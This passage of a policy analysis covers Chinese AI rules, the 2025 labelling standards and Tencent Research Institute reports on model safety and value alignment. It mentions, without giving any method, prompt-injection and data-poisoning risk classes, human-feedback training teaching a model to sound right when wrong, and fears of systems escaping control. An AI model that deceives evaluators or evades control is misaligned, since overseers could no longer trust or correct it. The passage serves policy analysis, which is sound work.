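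None of this is good evidence that Tencent influenced the measures. The government was already using the phrase. Yao and Duan don't work for Tencent, and anyone who had trained a large model would have objected to the guarantee. Many Chinese companies and scholars wanted a softer text. On 28 April 2023, while the CAC was still taking comments, the Politburo, the party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of general-purpose AI as well as to its risks. Several of the ministries that co-signed the final version are responsible for promoting industry and science. Any of these could explain the changes without Tencent's involvement.

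Yao wanted developers to think about safety throughout training, but under the research exemption, the Measures' duties don't apply to a model that its developer hasn't yet offered to the public. This difference counts against the forum as a source.

Neither version names its drafters, and comments on the draft went to the CAC privately. If Tencent submitted comments, they could have had substantial influence without leaving a public trace. Influence therefore can't be ruled out, but the lack of a public record doesn't make it more likely.

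### Labels since September 2025

On labels, the Interim Measures only referred to the Deep Synthesis Provisions. This left unclear what a label should look like and what a platform should do when a user uploads unlabeled content. Several incidents made these questions more pressing. Over the 2024 National Day holiday, videos with a cloned voice of Lei Jun, the head of the phone maker Xiaomi, drew more than 120 million views. After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, an AI-generated picture of a child under rubble spread widely. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes both cases.

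In March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other bodies issued detailed rules, the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*, effective 1 September. AI services must add a visible label to content that might otherwise mislead the public. They must also add a label to the file's metadata (descriptive information stored inside the file) that identifies the company that generated the content and gives the item's number.

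The mandatory standard that accompanies the Measures sets the details. A written label must contain "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, and "generated" or "synthesised". On a picture or video, the height of the lettering must be at least 5 percent of the frame's shortest side. A video must show the label for at least two seconds at the start. An audio file can use a spoken notice or a rhythm of short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". The metadata field must have "AIGC" in its name, which makes the industry's term part of a compulsory file format.

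A television station that puts an actor's face on a stand-in must show a label in the picture at the start of the episode, and may show it again in the middle or at the end. Under the two-second rule, the label need not stay on screen for the whole episode. The Measures also require a notice in the area around the video player.

Platforms such as WeChat have to check what users upload, and there are three possible outcomes:

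1. If the metadata identify the file as AI-generated, the platform tells the public that it is.
2. If the metadata contain nothing but the user declares the content as AI-generated, the platform tells the public that it may be.
3. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI output.

The platform then writes its own name and a number into the metadata. The third case is the most expensive for a company like Tencent because it depends on detection. It also matters most for deception, since a screenshot loses the original metadata and a dishonest user won't declare anything. The Measures encourage but don't require watermarks in the content itself, which are harder to remove. A lawyer quoted by Geopolitechs thought the rules' success might depend on how well labels resist tampering and whether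 reliable detection tools exist.

An exception that suits film studios lets users ask for a copy without a visible label if the user agreement makes clear that the duty to label has passed to them. The service must record who received the copy and keep that record for at least six months.

WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, introduced labelling features on the day the rules took effect, according to SiliconANGLE's *China's top social media platforms take steps to comply with new AI* (2025). People who post on a public WeChat account must state whether a text, picture or video is AI-generated and choose a category such as news, entertainment or personal opinion. WeChat may also add visible or invisible labels, and it penalises users who remove labels, The Decoder reported. These requirements are nearly identical to the duties in the Measures. They are evidence of compliance,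 but do not indicate that Tencent helped design the system.

### Who wrote the standards

Standards are the only part of this process where companies are regularly named in public. The three recommended standards of April 2025, on generative AI services, training data and data annotation, each list dozens of drafting organisations. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant and the video platform Kuaishou are on all three lists. DeepSeek is on the list for generative AI services, and Tencent is on none of the three. Tencent is also not listed among the drafters of an industry association's standard on managing AI labels (中国电子信息行业联合会, 2025), although Huawei Cloud and Kuaishou are.

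The mandatory labelling standard is less informative about who wrote it. Its foreword names the party office that proposed it, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, but no drafters, so Tencent may or may not have contributed. Zhang Linghan, a law professor, recalled that the drafters thought a lot about what platforms should do with unlabelled uploads. Tencent had more at stake in that question than in almost any other the standard covers, but Zhang did not say which companies had argued for what.

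## What do the reports on large models say about safety and value alignment?

In January 2024 Tencent Research Institute shifted its focus from AI-generated content to the models themselves with its *Large Model Safety and Ethics Research Report 2024* (大模型安全与伦理研究报告2024), which draws on work from 2023. The institute wrote it with Tencent's Hunyuan model team, Tencent's Zhuque security laboratory, a school of Tsinghua University and a laboratory of Zhejiang University, according to ChinAI's *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024), an issue of Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter. The full report is hard to obtain, but Anderson (2024) summarises it briefly in English in *Tencent Report*, and Tencent's later publications add detail on some points.

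The report mainly covers security engineering, or how a company keeps intruders away from its model, and ethics. The ethics discussion is mostly about value alignment, which means making a model's behaviour accord with human intentions and values. The two subjects require different skills, which probably explains the mix of authors.

### One word for safety and security

The word 安全 in the Chinese title means both "safety" and "security". In English, security usually means protecting a system from attackers, and safety means protecting people from the system. Ding's headline for the first newsletter on the report has "Security", but the list of links below it calls the same report "Safety and Ethics". A week later, Ding (2024) used "Security" in both places in *Tencent Res. Institute Tackles Value Alignment*.

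The double meaning gives the report a very wide scope. A stolen copy of a model, a leaked home address and a chatbot's dangerous medical advice are all 安全 problems. Treating them together makes some sense, because one incident can be both a security problem and an alignment problem, as when a customer talks a shop's chatbot into paying refunds it shouldn't.

The drawback is that people can mistake progress on one for progress on the other. A company that has secured its servers can truthfully claim better 安全 ("safety" or "security"), although its model may be no more honest than before.

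### Securing the model

In Anderson's summary of the security advice, a company first has to protect its source code, the process by which engineers develop it, and the computers they work on. Before launch, it should also strengthen four layers of the service. For a shop's chatbot that runs in a mini-program (a small app inside WeChat), the client side is the software on the customer's phone. The link layer carries messages between the phone and the servers, the service layer passes each question to the model and returns the answer, and the infrastructure is the underlying machinery. After launch, the company should focus on whatever outsiders can reach, such as web pages, apps, mini-programs and the interfaces that other software uses.

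Little of this is specific to AI, and a bank would do much the same for its payment app. For weaknesses peculiar to language models, the report highlights a list of ten from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an international non-profit that catalogues common software flaws. The 2023 edition of the list covers these classes:

- inputs that override the developer's instructions
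- other software acting on a model's output without checking it
- tampering with training data
- requests that exhaust the model's computing power
- flaws in components from outside suppliers
- leaks of confidential information
- badly designed plug-ins
- models with more power to act than they need
- users who trust a model too much
- theft of the model

The list mixes security with safety. Most of its entries are about attackers, but a model can also misuse excessive permissions by mistake, and users can be too trusting without any attack. The list has become a standard reference in China. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that the state think tank CAICT also cited it in a 2025 report.

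Tencent Research Institute's *2024大模型十大趋势* (2024) gives a clearer account of what Tencent did with its own model, Hunyuan. The institute published this report on ten trends in large models with several partners in July 2024. Cao Jianfeng, the institute's main author on AI ethics, wrote the chapter on alignment. Cao lists four practices for Hunyuan: testing how the model handles prompts, staging mock attacks by a "red team" (a "blue army" in Chinese), protecting source code, and checking the infrastructure for vulnerabilities. Cao refers readers to the January report for these practices. The chapter concludes that Hunyuan has a "relatively complete" set of safety capabilities but gives no test results to support this.

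### What alignment means, and why Tencent wants it

According to Anderson, the January report defines value alignment as bringing a model's behaviour and objectives into line with human values, preferences, ethical principles and intentions. These four can conflict. If a user asks for an advertisement that exaggerates what a vitamin pill does, following the user's intention would violate ordinary ethics. An engineer can't tell from the definition which should take priority.

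Cao's definition six months later is similar, but adds the aim of a safe, honest, useful and harmless assistant. That aim is close to the American company Anthropic's "helpful, honest and harmless" formula.

According to the January report, AI needs to be aligned so that people can trust it and work with it safely. Cao adds that AI systems will make more and more decisions in place of people, so alignment is also a matter of control and a precondition for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work.

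The January report reviews four groups of methods:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with people scoring a model's answers. Developers use the scores to train the model towards answers that people rate highly. People can only reward what they notice, however, so the method can also teach a model to sound right when it is wrong.
- Scalable oversight is for work that people cannot easily check themselves, such as a very long computer program. One approach is to have a second model look for faults, so that a person only has to judge whether each criticism is fair. This helps only if the second model is reliable enough to find the faults that matter.
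- Training data intervention changes what the model learns from. Developers remove harmful or biased text, or add examples of the behaviour they want. They can't foresee everything a model will infer from the text that remains.
- Explainable AI tries to show why a model gave a particular answer. It is a way of finding faults more than of correcting them, but it could reveal a model that gives good answers for bad reasons. Tencent had already published a whole report on the subject in January 2022.

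Cao also discusses Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which developers write a set of principles and the model evaluates its own answers against them. He calls this a top-down method and human feedback a bottom-up one, and thinks they reach the same result. This view overrates both methods. People who score answers may disagree without stating their reasons, whereas a written list at least lets outsiders see what the developer chose.

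His main evidence that alignment works is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained with an extra reward for safe behaviour. GPT-4 scored 40 percent higher than GPT-3.5 on tests of truthfulness and was 82 percent less likely to answer requests for prohibited content. But these were OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI had used human feedback to train GPT-3.5 too, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from human feedback.

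### How much of this was new?

Nearly all the alignment research in the two reports came from abroad. Cao takes his methods, examples and evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models*, by Yi and Xie of Microsoft's research arm in Beijing, had already surveyed the field in a Chinese computing journal in 2023, before the January report. A digest of foreign work can still be useful to Chinese officials and managers, and the institute's readers were more likely to be lawyers than engineers.

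The parts about Tencent's own engineering are more original, because only Tencent could describe how it protects Hunyuan. Cao also offers his own grouping of new risks: people will hand decisions over to machines, turn to machines instead of other people for emotional support, and use technology to enhance their bodies and brains. He proposes a rule for the second risk, that contact between people and AI must strengthen the ties between people.

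That rule fits poorly in a report on business trends. Another chapter of the report predicts that AI companions will open a new market within two to three years. It names psychological dependence as a problem to solve, but also counts users' growing dependence on their companions among the benefits of giving the software a better memory.

### Whose values?

Both reports refer to "human" values as if people agreed on them. Neither says outright whose values these are, but Ma Lizhuang, a computer scientist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, comes closest in a preface to the trends report. Ma writes that experts or recognised authorities have to give a model its final training so that its output conforms to social ethics, policies and regulations.

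This is a fair description of what Chinese law requires. Because the Interim Measures require "core socialist values", a provider in China cannot leave the choice of values to its users or its ethicists. In February 2024, within weeks of the institute's report, the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published a document on assessing these services, which covered violations of core socialist values, discrimination and commercial offences, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* also finds that the party's definitions of "safety" make up a substantial part of the CAC's tests for models.

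The methods in the January report work just as well for this purpose. If a user asks a chatbot whether a government policy was a mistake, the chatbot could set out the criticisms or politely change the subject. Training with human feedback will produce whichever answer the company tells its raters to prefer. Similarly, the fall in GPT-4's answers to "prohibited" requests is a gain in safety only if one accepts OpenAI's list of prohibitions.

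Some evidence suggests that models from different countries express different values. Hu and Yan (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Value Alignment in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, had GPT-4 Turbo and Baidu's ERNIE 4.0 write 720 commentaries on 120 major international news stories from 2012 to 2023. The Chinese model's default values were closer to the line that China officially promotes, while the American model was better at adopting other values when prompted. The experiment can't separate the effect of deliberate alignment from that of training data, since a model trained mostly on Chinese news may pick up its outlook without anyone intending it.

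In China, "value alignment" has to cover two different goals. One is to stop a model from deceiving its user or doing something the user never wanted, which is as useful in China as in the United States. The other is political compliance. The institute's reports would be more informative if they separated the two, but a Chinese company has little to gain from drawing attention to the difference.

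### Loss of control and catastrophic misuse

The summary of the January report lists data leaks, invasions of privacy and attacks on models as the concrete dangers. The report recommends modelling the overall risks of AI, building systematic safety evaluations, and making models more transparent and explainable. It also calls on government, industry and universities to keep exploring, and on companies to share good practice. These suggestions are sensible but not binding. Anderson mentions neither loss of control nor mass-casualty weapons.

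Writing in July, Cao reports that some people in the industry fear extreme risks from future AI, and that scientists worry about systems that escape control and threaten human survival. He writes that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had said they would test each new model for dangerous abilities and release it only if the risk was below a set threshold, reducing the risk first if necessary. Anthropic had placed Claude 3, its latest model at the time, at the second of its safety levels, so it could offer the model to the public.

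He doesn't recommend thresholds for Tencent or China. He asks government to encourage alignment work and to help produce guidelines, industry standards and technical specifications. His only example of deliberate misuse is the deepfake, and he doesn't discuss biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

In September 2024 the institute's dean, Si, repeated the request for alignment guidelines and standards almost word for word in his article for the journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. But he warned against "blindly magnifying" risks that might appear in the future. He wanted China's planned AI law to be a "development law" that helps companies reach the market. He argued that existing rules on content and data were enough for safety and that the law should add no new barriers to entry.

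That same month, according to *AI Safety in China*, TC260 published a safety framework that discussed biological misuse, cyber misuse and loss of control. The framework was not a formal standard, but a government standards committee was by then giving these dangers more attention than the head of Tencent's think tank thought they should get.

### Alignment as a selling point

In the title of his chapter, Cao calls alignment an important competitive strength for large model products. He argues that ChatGPT succeeded because training with human feedback made it useful and kept it from causing much offence, and that American companies had built a market advantage this way. His argument has considerable merit. A chatbot that ignores instructions or insults customers won't sell, so a company has its own reasons to fix it.

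The argument works less well for harms that customers don't see or don't mind. A user who wants help with a scam is satisfied if the model complies, and the victim has no say in which model the user buys. A company also doesn't bear all the harm from a disaster. The commercial case therefore supports Si's opposition to new rules only where customers' interests match everyone else's, and they are most likely to differ on catastrophic risk.

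Tencent's current policy is more general than either report. Tencent's undated Responsible AI Principles contain five points:

1. AI should always serve humanity.
2. Tencent manages risks to privacy, data security and fairness, and tries to prevent misuse.
3. It sets "safety red lines" and has a procedure for finding and handling hazards from development through to operation.
4. It tells users what its AI can and cannot do, with explanations or labels.
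5. It works with others on technical standards.

The word "alignment" does not appear. The red lines could be equivalent to the American thresholds, but Tencent doesn't specify what they are or what happens if a model crosses one.

Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at the institute, rejects the concept of value alignment in *Value alignment is a pseudo-concept* (Wang, 2026; available in an AI-made English translation) and retracts an earlier article that defended it. Wang gives three reasons. People's deepest values conflict and have no common measure, so a model has no fixed target to align with. "Humanity" has never appointed anyone to speak for it, which leaves a few American companies as its "ghostwriters". People and AI also influence each other, because people who use AI every day come to think and write more like it.

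The second reason is the strongest, and it applies to the institute's earlier reports as much as to Anthropic. The first reason proves less than Wang wants, because an engineer can stop a model from claiming to have run a test it never ran even if philosophers haven't settled what justice is. The January report's definition also covered intentions as well as values, and intentions are often clear enough to check.

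Wang would replace alignment with public deliberation. Companies would have to disclose who drafted a model's values, which groups took part and how they settled disagreements. Wang would also drop words such as "superintelligence" and "AGI" from the public debate and limit it to problems people can already observe. Cao, by contrast, had presented alignment as the way to make AGI safe. Wang's approach would leave little room to prepare for dangers before they appear. Zilan Qian, who published the translation, objects to it for this reason, arguing that policy takes time and AI moves fast.

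Every company Wang criticises is American. The essay doesn't discuss Tencent or the Chinese state's role in deciding what Chinese models may output.

### Did Tencent's own models change?

Tencent took several steps after January 2024 that fit the institute's proposals, best recorded in its *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2024*. The company helped develop a Shenzhen standard on the value alignment of pre-trained models, the kind of document Cao and Si had asked for. In December 2024 it signed an industry alliance's safety commitments, which cover safety teams, testing, data security and transparency. It also has an internal procedure for assessing and approving new generative AI products, and has run safety tests with more than a thousand employees at a time.

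Tencent doesn't attribute any of these steps to the institute's report. The steps may well have influenced the report instead, at least on security, since Hunyuan's team co-wrote it and was describing what it already did. Some of the steps also have other obvious causes. For example, Hunyuan was among the first models to complete the government's filing process, which the law requires.

The certificates are also weak evidence. In May 2024 Hunyuan passed a check by China's centre for graded cybersecurity protection, which concerns security more than alignment. Tencent attributes the pass to how securely its engineers designed and developed the system. In December the World Digital Technology Academy and the Greater China branch of the Cloud Security Alliance recognised Tencent's AI as safe, trustworthy and responsible. Tencent had helped to write two of the academy's testing standards that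 April, and its cloud division is a senior member of the alliance. Such ties are common in standards work, but they make the award less persuasive than published results from an independent tester.

Neither the 2024 report's chapter on AI safety nor the Responsible AI Principles contains better evidence, such as a measured change in how Hunyuan behaves or a release that Tencent delayed because a model failed a test. Tencent mentions research on "implanting" social ethics in its AI products but doesn't specify whose ethics or how well this works.

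Wang proposes a tougher test of whether companies publish their alignment budgets and computing power in a form that auditors can check. Tencent reports 33,145 attendances at its information security training in 2024, but its chapter on AI safety has no figure for what the company spends on alignment.
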